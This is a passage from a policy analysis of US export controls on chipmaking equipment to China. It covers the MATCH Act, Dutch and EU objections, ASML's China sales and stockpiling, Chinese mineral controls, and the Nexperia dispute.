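The Senate bill's text from the U.S. Congress also gives partners 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90. The House substitute thus allows more time at first, but its maximum delay is only 60 days longer, at 300 days compared with 240 under the other two. If the president signed a law with the substitute's deadlines in late December 2026, partners would have until about the end of August 2027, or late October with the extension.

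The substitute applies to "key chokepoint" equipment, meaning machines and components that no country of concern makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and any others that the secretary of state designates from an existing American list. Officials would review the equipment list every year, so a machine could in principle drop off it once a Chinese company made a good equivalent in quantity. Equipment that the bill covers automatically would stay on the list whatever China achieved. This equipment seems to include both older and newer immersion scanners, because the substitute omits one of the technical limits that now separate them.

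Several other provisions would close gaps in the partners' rules:

- **Chinese toolmakers.** The controls would cover exports of ordinary components to a Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment, not only exports of complete machines to chip factories.
- **Servicing.** The bill defines this to include remote work, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process, as well as repairs.
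- **American components.** Officials could restrict what foreign toolmakers do with essential American parts. The substitute's examples include DUV light sources, optics, lasers and power generators.
- **Existing exemptions.** The substitute lists removing the licence exemptions that partners now have as one way to extend American controls. The Dutch machine in the earlier example could then need an American licence like the Israeli one.

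The United States would also claim control over more foreign goods. A machine could come under American law if it had any controlled American content, or if it contained a chip that officials presumed was designed or made with American technology. An exporter could in theory rebut that presumption, but it would have to trace the history of every chip in the machine.

Factories in China that foreign companies already own would be exempt for as long as those companies kept them. This would protect the existing plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, but not any new ones. A partner could end the American controls on its exports by adopting matching ones. But if it later weakened its own controls, even just by approving more licences, American officials would have to restore theirs within 60 days of finding out, which would leave the partner much less discretion over the licences it issues.

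The servicing clause may reach further than its drafters intended. Most of the extended controls apply only to exports from countries that have not adopted them, but under the substitute, if even one country failed to adopt the controls, all servicing in the listed factories would require an American licence. If Israel did not adopt them, for example, a Japanese engineer could need a licence even though Japan had. American officials could lift the requirement for Japan afterwards.

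### The bill's progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8. In June, Baumgartner proposed adding it to the annual defence bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). This version kept the 240-day deadline and required American officials to consult partners when drawing up the lists. It also let officials keep their certifications to Congress confidential, which could help a partner willing to align but reluctant to provoke China by announcing it.

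By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Trump administration officials had given technical comments on the MATCH Act but not endorsed it.

Support grew after a scandal involving NVIDIA. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes reports that American intelligence officials regarded a former executive at one of NVIDIA's large customers as a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China called the espionage claims unfounded. The reports made it politically harder to oppose any bill on chips and China, even though they had nothing to do with lithography.

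On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leading lawmaker to approve including the three bills, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her unnamed sources said that negotiators had made few changes. The main change for toolmakers would let them service restricted machines with American permission, whereas an earlier text would have banned such servicing. This may be a small concession, because even under the April substitute, which required only a licence, officials were expected to review servicing applications under a presumption of denial.

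The MATCH Act was not yet law in early December, because Congress still had to publish and pass the final defence bill and the president had to sign it. The act's chances looked good, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but the White House often asks for changes at this stage.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors want to close two gaps. Chinese companies can use subsidiaries and front companies to get around controls on named factories, and partners sell machines and repairs to China that American companies are not allowed to sell. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), Ricketts says the present rules put American companies last. The substitute reflects this concern by forbidding officials to use the extension in a way that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors.

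Controls on whole companies address a weakness in the factory-based rules. A Chinese chipmaker can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to an advanced one, and an exporter in another country would probably never know. The example of the three inspection machines shows that the argument for controlling partners' exports is also sound.

Ricketts's office published endorsements of the bill from several research institutes. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET supports "partnering with our allies first and imposing extraterritorial controls second". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest. He cites this as evidence of how much equipment China still gets, but it also shows how much those countries would have to give up under the bill.

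FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that ending servicing could make Huawei's lithography machines obsolete within a few years. Immersion scanners need frequent servicing by experts, so their output would probably fall. The speed of the decline would depend on stocks of spare parts and on how well Chinese engineers learned to do the work. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites a pseudonymous lithography veteran who expects the machines to pass to a Chinese company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the scanners apart to study them. An anonymous expert is weak evidence for that specific outcome, but the general risk seems real.

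### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch foreign ministry says each country is responsible for its own security and therefore for its own export controls. It called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The ministry objects mainly to Washington making the decision, since the Netherlands already restricts many of the same machines and could add more restrictions without the US bill.

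The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill for months. Trade minister Sjoerdsma went to Washington about it in June and came away irritated (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said on a visit to Beijing in November that the government was focused on making sure the bill did not pass (Zhang, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, 2026). In early December, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise and planned to raise it with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (HotNews.ro, *Mutarea pregătită de SUA privind cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa*). Standing beside Jetten, French president Emmanuel Macron called for solidarity with any EU member under economic pressure, but did not mention the United States by name.

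Germany has also objected. UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США* notes that the rules could also affect Zeiss and Trumpf, ASML's main German suppliers. EU trade ministers have told the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, that they oppose the bill, according to *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik*, an investor page relaying a Digitimes report. The European Commission is coordinating a response with the Dutch government, which wants the EU to quickly examine what legal protection it could offer.

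The dispute also reflects different views of the threat. The Center for European Policy Analysis, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026), points out that Europe's main security problem is Russia and that many Europeans think Washington is too accommodating towards Moscow. A government that doubts American support against Russia has less reason to accept commercial losses for American policy on China. But the Netherlands still depends on the United States for its defence, which gives it more reason to avoid a quarrel.

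ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that restricting sales would push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster. ASML has an interest in this argument because it could lose revenue. Estimates of the loss range from about 10 per cent, according to JPMorgan, to 16 per cent, which Bernstein estimates for a complete ban on immersion scanners for China. Bernstein also estimates that local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. That supports Dassen's point but also weakens it, because Chinese companies were already replacing foreign machines while they could still buy many of them. A ban might not make the Chinese government much more determined to replace them, but it would give Chinese toolmakers customers who could no longer choose ASML, and that could matter more.

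Limits on DUV machines could also hurt chip buyers. According to the Hindustan Times, China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and could not expand that production without new DUV machines. The same article says that Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. Japan therefore faces much the same conflict as the Netherlands, though its losses would be spread over more kinds of machine.

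China's government has shown more restraint over the bill than its earlier warnings to the Netherlands might suggest. According to *ASML Aktie* (2026), another investor page, Sjoerdsma said he had seen no signs of planned retaliation in his talks with Chinese officials, who regarded the bill as an American matter. That could easily change if Dutch officials began to enforce similar rules themselves. The Netherlands might therefore face less risk of Chinese retaliation if Washington imposed the controls than if the Dutch adopted them voluntarily.

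### Why does Washington sell AI chips to China?

European politicians also accuse the United States of a double standard. Sjoerdsma complains that Washington lets very advanced AI chips go to China while asking its allies to hold back machines. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, says the policy "doesn't make any sense".

The charge has some basis. The Trump administration has allowed sales of NVIDIA's H200 to Chinese customers case by case. Eastland reports that NVIDIA earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026. But NVIDIA said it had stopped selling the H200 under its licences, and it tells investors to expect no revenue from China. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

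Bills in Congress would restrict both chips and the equipment to make them. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two chip bills in the defence package, would block sales of chips at Blackwell's level to China for at least 18 months. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who supports all three bills, said their purpose was to send China neither chips nor chipmaking equipment. But the ban starts one generation above the H200, so the administration could apparently keep licensing that chip while Dutch companies lost most of their scanner sales.

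In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended chip sales to China by arguing that selling it weaker American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. ASML could similarly argue that a Chinese factory that can buy older ASML scanners has less reason to help a Chinese competitor of ASML improve its scanners.

Scanners stay useful much longer than chips, so a government could reasonably allow some chip sales and still block scanner sales. This doesn't settle who should bear the cost. American toolmakers would also lose sales, but NVIDIA could keep a market in China that ASML would largely have to leave.

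### Would compulsion work?

Washington's strongest leverage comes from the American parts in ASML's machines, above all the light sources that Cymer makes in San Diego for EUV scanners and many DUV ones. These parts are ordinary American exports, so Washington can block them without using the foreign direct product rule. It could allow their export only on condition that no finished scanner goes to a listed factory. It could also restrict replacement parts for lasers already running in China.

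ASML could try to remove the American parts. That is unrealistic for EUV but more plausible for DUV, because Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, already makes lasers for immersion scanners. ASML would still have to replace the modules it builds in Connecticut, along with many smaller components, and customers would have to qualify the new machine. This would probably take several years, a long time compared with a law that expires after five. ASML would also need Japan's help, and Washington would be pressing Japan not to give it.

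Even a scanner without American parts would contain chips made with American equipment, so Washington could still claim jurisdiction over it under the bill. Enforcement would then depend on the threat of punishment, because ASML would no longer need American parts. ASML has research sites, factories and customers in the United States, so heavy fines or a ban on American supplies would be a credible threat.

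The EU could forbid European companies to comply with the MATCH Act by adding it to a 1996 regulation that already bars them from obeying certain American sanctions. But when the EU used this regulation to protect trade with Iran in 2018, large companies such as Total left Iran anyway because they couldn't risk losing access to the American financial system. ASML would probably obey the American law too.

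European governments have resisted Washington's controls more successfully before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries and foreign companies that used American technology. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors. In a case over oil-exploration equipment, a court in The Hague ruled that the American measures didn't excuse a Dutch subsidiary from delivering goods for the Soviet Union. Washington withdrew the measures that November. European companies already had some of the American turbine parts they needed for the pipeline, whereas ASML depends on a continuous supply from San Diego. European governments were also united in 1982, and the EU may not be united now if the cost falls mainly on one member.

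The effect on suppliers could last longer than the law. In its defence bill for 1999, Congress moved commercial satellites onto the munitions list, which made it very hard to launch a satellite with American parts on a Chinese rocket. The European manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space responded by designing satellites it described as free of controlled American parts, and China launched several of them from 2007. The company dropped the product line after American officials found that some of the components came from the United States. The effort to design out American parts took most of a decade and failed to remove all of them, but American suppliers lost business in the meantime.

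The MATCH Act would therefore probably stop most sales of covered machines fairly quickly, whether or not the partners agreed, but it would do less to make the partners willing to help. BIS relies on Dutch and Japanese officials to check shipments, share information about buyers and notice when a company moves work to a new subsidiary. Those officials could do the minimum if they thought Washington had made the decisions for them. Washington would have to press the partners again over each new type of equipment, and their companies would have a lasting reason to buy fewer parts from the United States.

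## How far do China and its suppliers depend on each other?

China still buys most of its chipmaking equipment from American, Dutch and Japanese companies, and the largest of these companies now get roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their revenue there. The suppliers need Chinese gallium and rare earths, and South Korea's two memory makers own large factories in China. Either side could therefore hurt the other by refusing to sell, though some refusals would do harm much sooner than others.

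### China's equipment purchases since 2022

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, has the most detailed sales figures. The committee wants tighter export controls, but it got its data from the five leading toolmakers: ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. These companies have 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking tools. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with them in fiscal 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022, and China's share of their combined revenue rose from about 25 per cent to 39 per cent.

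The companies' annual filings show which countries gained most from this increase. The amounts below are rounded, and the fiscal years end in different months.

| Supplier country | Sales to China, fiscal 2022 | Sales to China, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA) | $15 billion | $21 billion |
| Netherlands (ASML) | $3 billion | $11 billion |
| Japan (Tokyo Electron) | $5 billion | $6 billion |

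ASML received more than half of the extra spending. The table understates Japan's sales because it leaves out Screen, Nikon and other Japanese companies. Chinese customs data would include those companies but understate American sales, because the data record where a machine was shipped from, and American toolmakers ship many machines from Singapore and Malaysia.

The committee also looked at sales to "restricted" Chinese companies, meaning those on any of three American government lists. One of those lists only limits investment, so a sale to a restricted company may be legal even without a licence. Between 2022 and 2024, the American toolmakers' sales to companies that were already restricted fell 56 per cent, to $786 million. Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to such companies more than tripled, reaching $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively in 2024. American officials have these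 sales in mind when they complain that the allies' rules don't cover named buyers.

The controls on named companies also moved some American sales to other Chinese buyers. Lam's sales to companies already restricted fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024. But its sales to all the companies on the lists by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, so most of its new business was with companies that Washington had not yet listed. The House Select Committee on the CCP thinks some of them were standing in for the listed ones. Suppliers could also often get licences to sell to listed companies. One toolmaker applied 196 times between 2021 and 2024 to supply SMIC or its affiliates, and BIS approved 110 applications and refused 22. The approved machines were probably for older chips.

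### How much ASML sells to China, and how many machines it has there

ASML reports that China accounted for 29.1 per cent of its total net sales in 2025, which include servicing and upgrades. News reports give both this figure and 33 per cent, which is China's share of system sales, meaning sales of machines alone. TrendForce traces the 33 per cent to ASML's earnings presentation. ASML's *Financial performance* gives total sales of €32.7 billion and system sales of €24.5 billion, so China accounted for about €9.5 billion of the total, including about €8.1 billion for machines.

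Reporters often confuse the two measures. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) and IO+ both wrongly describe the 33 per cent as a share of total sales. The €10.8 billion that follows from IO+'s numbers is therefore about €1.3 billion too high.

IO+ puts the number of ASML machines in China at more than 300, while other reports put it at about 1,400. ASML's sales figures don't give a total, but 300 is clearly too low if all types of machine are counted. ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, and the House committee found that 59 per cent of its units went to China that year, which is nearly 250 machines. The 1,400 figure apparently includes older scanners and measuring equipment, so it could be about right, but it is unconfirmed.

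The lower figure fits a count of immersion scanners. The Center for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese-owned factories imported 343 of them between 2012 and early 2026, including about 270 NXT:1980i models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026) explains that the estimate leaves out foreign-owned factories in China and doesn't subtract retired machines.

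Tom's Hardware warns that nobody can reconstruct the think tank's yearly numbers from ASML's accounts, but they are plausible. The think tank's 90 machines for 2024 would be 70 per cent of the 129 immersion scanners ASML sold worldwide, the same share the House committee reports. But the think tank may have used the committee's percentage to make its estimate, in which case the match is little evidence that the estimate is right.

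### Stockpiling and servicing

Chinese factories bought heavily whenever they knew a restriction was coming. In November 2023, weeks before the Dutch government stopped most shipments of newer immersion scanners, China imported about $760 million of lithography machines from the Netherlands, roughly ten times as much as a year earlier. After that, Chinese orders for the newer models fell to zero, and orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China's share of the immersion scanners ASML sold rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.

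Not all of this was stockpiling. ASML has said its 2024 deliveries to China were high partly because it was filling old orders that shortages had delayed. China was also building many new factories for ordinary chips, and a scanner already printing wafers there adds to current production instead of sitting in reserve. But such a factory can become a reserve later if its owner moves the scanner to an advanced plant or sends half-finished wafers between the two plants.

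A stock of machines is worth much less without servicing. The laser in an immersion scanner fires about 6,000 pulses a second, so the chamber that produces the light wears out and engineers have to replace it regularly. Lenses also degrade, and the stages that carry the wafer drift out of alignment. Alignment matters most for advanced chips, because making 7-nanometre chips without EUV takes repeated exposures, each of which has to land within a few nanometres of the last. The NXT:1980i can match patterns from two different machines to within 2.5 nanometres. If this error doubled, the scanner could probably still make many older chips, but far fewer of its 7-nanometre chips would work. A ban on servicing would therefore hurt advanced production more than the rest of China's chip industry, at least at first.

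ASML's accounts suggest that China bought roughly €1.4 billion of service from the company in 2025 and €1.3 billion in 2024. These figures are China's total purchases minus its purchases of machines, and they include upgrades as well as repairs. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to two Chinese chipmakers with links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications that the House committee saw. ASML can still send most parts from the Netherlands without American permission.

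How long Chinese factories could manage without foreign engineers is uncertain. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), a paper from a Washington research institute that supports tighter controls, reports that experts expect China would struggle to keep its lithography machines running. For other equipment, China may have its own source of parts. SemiWiki reports Gregory Allen of CSIS as saying that some Chinese copies of American machines are so close to the originals that the spare parts are interchangeable. A Chinese company that makes parts for its own etching tool can then also repair the American tool it copied.

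### What Chinese companies can make themselves

Lithography is still China's weakest area. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, partly by reverse-engineering older ASML equipment (see also TrendForce, 2025). The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. ASML replied that copying its technology "is no small feat" and that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China (SemiWiki). In October 2026 a Chinese company showed a prototype EUV light source and said that 90 per cent of it was made in China (Segye Ilbo, *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?*, 2026). The remaining 10 per cent could include the hardest parts, and a light source needs mirrors, stages and extensive testing before it can print anything.

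China has got further with immersion scanners, but the House committee found in October 2025 that no Chinese company had yet produced a commercially viable one. SMIC was then testing a prototype from Yuliangsheng, a subsidiary of the state-owned toolmaker SiCarrier. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said a year later that the likelihood of major competition from China was "still pretty low" (Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026)). He has an interest in reassuring investors, but independent researchers have reached a similar view. CSET's July 2025 study found that China had made little progress in lithography over the previous five years, according to Fang (2025), in *China Faces ‘Critical Chokepoint’ in Advanced Chipmaking Tools, Think Tank Says*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry analyst, expects Chinese lithography machines to become gradually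 more competitive between 2028 and 2030, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* in Global Times, a state newspaper that is unlikely to understate China's progress.

Chinese companies make **etching and deposition** tools in volume. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of about 30 billion yuan ($4 billion) in 2024, and the etching specialist AMEC had about 9 billion yuan. These sales are stronger evidence than any prototype because customers paid for the machines, but they don't show that the machines work well enough for the most difficult steps in making an advanced chip, such as atomic layer deposition.

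High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the main limit on China's AI chips at present. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, plans to produce HBM on a larger scale, but it may not succeed. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the think tank believes that Chinese factories could use the NXT:1980i to make HBM2 and HBM2E, which are about three generations behind the HBM4 in NVIDIA's Rubin. Huawei said in September 2025 that its next Ascend processors would use memory of its own design. One version would reach up to 4 terabytes a second, compared with 22 for Rubin's memory. Huawei didn't say who would manufacture the memory or in what quantity.

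**AI chips** are in volume production too, but estimates of the volume vary widely. The House committee collected three for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025:

- The American government's assessment was no more than 200,000.
- Press reports gave the equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's most powerful model.
- One outside analysis gave 800,000, but expected a fall to about 300,000 in 2026 if China still lacked memory.

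Most of the disagreement is about stockpiles. While its stock of foreign memory lasted, Huawei could make far more chips than China's own memory production would allow. Samsung is thought to have shipped roughly 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024. At eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for about 875,000 910Cs if Huawei had got them all. The high estimate for 2025 is therefore possible, but it isn't evidence that China could sustain that output.

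Even 800,000 would be far fewer than the more than 14 million AI chips the committee expected American companies to produce and deploy in the United States in 2025, many of them two to four times as powerful as a 910C.

Scanners don't seem to be the main limit on Huawei's output. The think tank estimates that a single NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 910C-equivalent chips a year in a Chinese factory with enough other equipment. If so, two or three of China's 270 machines would have been enough for all the AI chips the American government thought Huawei made in 2025. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) similarly argues that China's several hundred DUV machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026. Both claims are about what the scanners could do, but most of them are busy with other products, and finished chips also require good yields,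 memory and packaging. Stopping further scanner sales might therefore make little difference to AI chip production for a while, although it would matter more if China solved its memory problem.

### How much the toolmakers depend on China

China's share of revenue fell at all five toolmakers in the most recent full year in the table. The figures come from the companies' annual filings.

| Company | Fiscal year ends in | China's share of revenue, year ending in 2024 | Year ending in 2025 |
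|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | March | 44% | Just over 40% |
| KLA | June | 43% | 33% |
| Lam Research | June | 42% | 34% |
| Applied Materials | October | 37% | 30% |
| ASML | December | 36% | 29% |

The decline continued at ASML in 2026, when China's share of system sales was 19 per cent in the first quarter, 14 per cent in the second and 23 per cent in the third. ASML expects about 20 per cent for the year. China's share can fall even when its purchases hold steady. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports total revenue of €11.66 billion for the third quarter, including €3.29 billion from servicing and upgrades. China's 23 per cent of the remaining system sales is about €1.9 billion, close to its 2025 average of €2 billion a quarter. Its share was smaller mainly because customers in Taiwan and South Korea bought much more.

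Some toolmakers' executives have said they could manage without China. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, expected only a "temporary hiccup" if China were excluded from growth, because customers would build the factories elsewhere. KLA's chief executive said much the same. Their argument is more convincing while demand is strong, and ASML expects orders to exceed its production capacity in 2027 and 2028. But the machines China buys aren't always the ones other customers want. In 2025 ASML sold more DUV machines in China than it had expected, while demand for them elsewhere was weak. ASML could not offer TSMC a scanner meant for a Chinese car-chip factory in place of an EUV machine.

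The toolmakers would also feel a ban sooner than China would. They would lose the sales in the first quarter, while Chinese factories could keep running for some time with the machines and parts they already had. This helps explain why companies lobby hard against restrictions that their executives say they could survive.

### Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China

By common estimates, Samsung makes up to 40 per cent of its flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi and has bought Intel's flash memory factory in Dalian. Both companies make their high-bandwidth memory in South Korea, so losing the Chinese factories would not directly stop the supply of memory for AI chips. But it would make ordinary memory scarcer, and the companies would have to choose which products to make in their remaining factories.

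These factories depend on American equipment, and Washington has changed the terms for importing it several times. The one-year permissions of October 2022 became open-ended in October 2023, when BIS named both companies as trusted users that could import approved equipment without individual licences. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end that status on 31 December. It intended to license what the factories needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. Just before the deadline, the companies reportedly received annual approvals for 2026.

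Annual approval lets Washington change the terms every year, which makes long-term investment risky for the Korean companies. Memory makers have to move to a new generation of technology every few years to stay competitive, so a factory that can't upgrade slowly loses value even if it never closes. To work around the ban on EUV scanners, SK Hynix has reportedly planned to send wafers from Wuxi to South Korea for the EUV steps and then back. China has some influence too, since it could interfere with factories that cost tens of billions of dollars and their owners cannot move.

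### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It is also the leading producer of germanium and refines most of the world's rare earths.

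AI processors are made mostly of silicon, so a gallium shortage would not stop TSMC the way a photoresist shortage would. Gallium goes into power electronics and radio chips, and germanium into infrared optics and optical fibre, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) explains. Data centres need some of these parts for their power supplies and optical links. Rare earths matter more for chipmaking equipment. Neodymium magnets move the stages in a scanner, and yttrium oxide coatings protect the walls of etching chambers from plasma. ASML lists restrictions on such materials as a risk to itself and its suppliers.

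China's position in gallium passes the first chokepoint test because almost nobody else produces it. It is weaker on replacement time, since a new extraction line might take a few years, compared with decades for an EUV scanner. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, which many countries do, and they stopped extracting it mainly because China sold it so cheaply. The world uses only several hundred tonnes of gallium a year, so a government could afford to store several years' supply. In the short run, however, China's controls have worked. During the trade war of 2025, the threat of losing rare earths helped persuade Washington to back down and make concessions that it had refused to make for diplomatic reasons alone.

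China has also copied the American approach to controlling foreign products. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence for certain goods if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The usual American threshold is 25 per cent. For a $100 million machine, $100,000 worth of magnets would have been enough. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below. China suspended the rule before this part took effect.

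China has suspended several of its controls until January 2027 as part of a trade truce with the United States. The table draws on VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
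| Stricter checks on graphite for the United States (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Wider rare earth controls, and controls on industrial diamonds and battery technology (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| General licensing of gallium, germanium and other listed minerals | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | In force |

Because general licensing continues, Chinese officials can still delay or refuse a shipment without ending the truce. Licensing also gives the Chinese government useful information about its rivals' supply chains, because foreign buyers must tell it what they use the materials for. The suspensions might not last. China said the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips broke the two presidents' understandings, and it warned of countermeasures.

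### The restrictions on Japan

On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's armed forces and to any other Japanese user if the goods would strengthen Japan's military. It also barred companies in other countries from passing such Chinese goods on to those users. The ban came after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response.

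The wording gives Chinese officials a lot of discretion, because many Japanese industrial companies do some defence work. China said ordinary civilian trade would not be affected. The next day it opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chip factories use to deposit silicon films. This was riskier for China than withholding minerals, because a tariff on the gas would raise costs for Chinese chipmakers.

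The dispute was about Taiwan, not chip equipment, but it affects how Japan weighs export controls. China's truce with the United States doesn't appear to cover the ban, so Japan could face Chinese retaliation for following American policy while American companies benefit from a suspension that Washington negotiated for itself.

### The Nexperia dispute

China can also retaliate through factories on its territory, as the Dutch government found in October 2025. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes huge numbers of simple chips for cars and other products. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, which the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed company.

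The next day, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency law to stop Nexperia from moving assets or making major decisions without his approval. A Dutch court then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. The minister said he was worried that Nexperia was being badly run and that Europe could lose the company's technology. He denied acting under American pressure, but court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to be replaced for Nexperia to avoid the restrictions.

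China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70 per cent of the chips that Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, so the company could not deliver enough finished chips. Carmakers ran short of them within weeks, and Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico. China began to allow civilian exports again after President Trump and President Xi met at the end of October, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November. Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations were still in dispute, and the Dutch side had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant.

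The missing Nexperia parts cost only a few cents each and were not technically difficult to make, but carmakers couldn't replace them quickly because they first had to test and approve new ones. Nexperia doesn't make AI chips, so the case is only indirect evidence about power over AI hardware. It does show that legal authority over a company's headquarters is of limited use when another government has authority over the factory. The dispute also made the Dutch more cautious. Segye Ilbo reports that relations with China cooled sharply afterward, and that Prime Minister Jetten plans to visit China in spring 2027, when ASML's business there is likely to be a major topic.

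### Do controls delay China or speed up its replacement of foreign tools?

Supporters of tighter controls argue that China was already trying as hard as it could to replace foreign equipment, so losing access would mainly slow it down. The House committee adds that Chinese toolmakers may already have more state money than they can use. CNAS argues that sales help China replace foreign tools, because Chinese engineers learn from the machines and from the people who service them. But ASML's managers expect a ban to speed up Chinese development. Fouquet says customers have little reason to develop their own tools while they can buy ASML's.

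China wanted to make its own chipmaking equipment before the export controls began. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, China's 2015 industrial plan aimed for Chinese companies to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020, and to make an immersion scanner by 2025. China missed these targets by a wide margin. In 2020, when foreign companies could still sell it nearly everything except EUV scanners, local toolmakers had only about 6 per cent of the Chinese market. Chinese chipmakers evidently had little interest in local machines while they could buy foreign ones.

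By 2023 that share had risen to 14 per cent, and Bernstein puts it at more than a quarter in 2026. It grew by nearly 3 percentage points a year up to 2023 and by about 4 a year since then. The faster growth fits ASML's argument, but the estimates come from different sources and may not cover the same equipment. The share was also growing before the main controls of October 2022.

Chinese companies have gained most in etching, deposition and cleaning equipment, which is easier to learn to make than lithography equipment. This gives some support to the other side, because if losing access were the main cause of Chinese progress, progress should have been fastest in lithography, where the restrictions started earliest and have been strictest. Technical difficulty seems to matter more than motivation. Fouquet partly concedes this, saying that a China without access would have "a lot more motivation"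 but still a very long way to go.

China's output of advanced chips also suggests that the export controls have delayed it. According to the House committee, China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown only a little since the controls began, while its share of older chips has risen. China might have had trouble with advanced chips anyway, but SMIC would almost certainly be further ahead if it had been able to buy EUV scanners. Global Times points instead to China's chip exports, which doubled in value to $257 billion in the first eight months of 2026, mostly because the average price nearly doubled. The number of chips exported rose by only about 4 per cent. Memory was expensive everywhere that year, and the exports include chips from Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China.

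China's industrial policy makes it hard to tell how much of its shift to domestic chipmaking equipment was caused by American export controls. Its main state chip fund has raised about $100 billion in three rounds since 2014. The latest round, of roughly $48 billion, gives priority to equipment, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* notes that this followed the tightening of the controls. The controls may therefore account for some of the third round, but they don't account for the first two, and nobody knows how large the third would have been without them. Officials have also reportedly told chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. A chipmaker that complies will replace foreign tools even if it could still import them.

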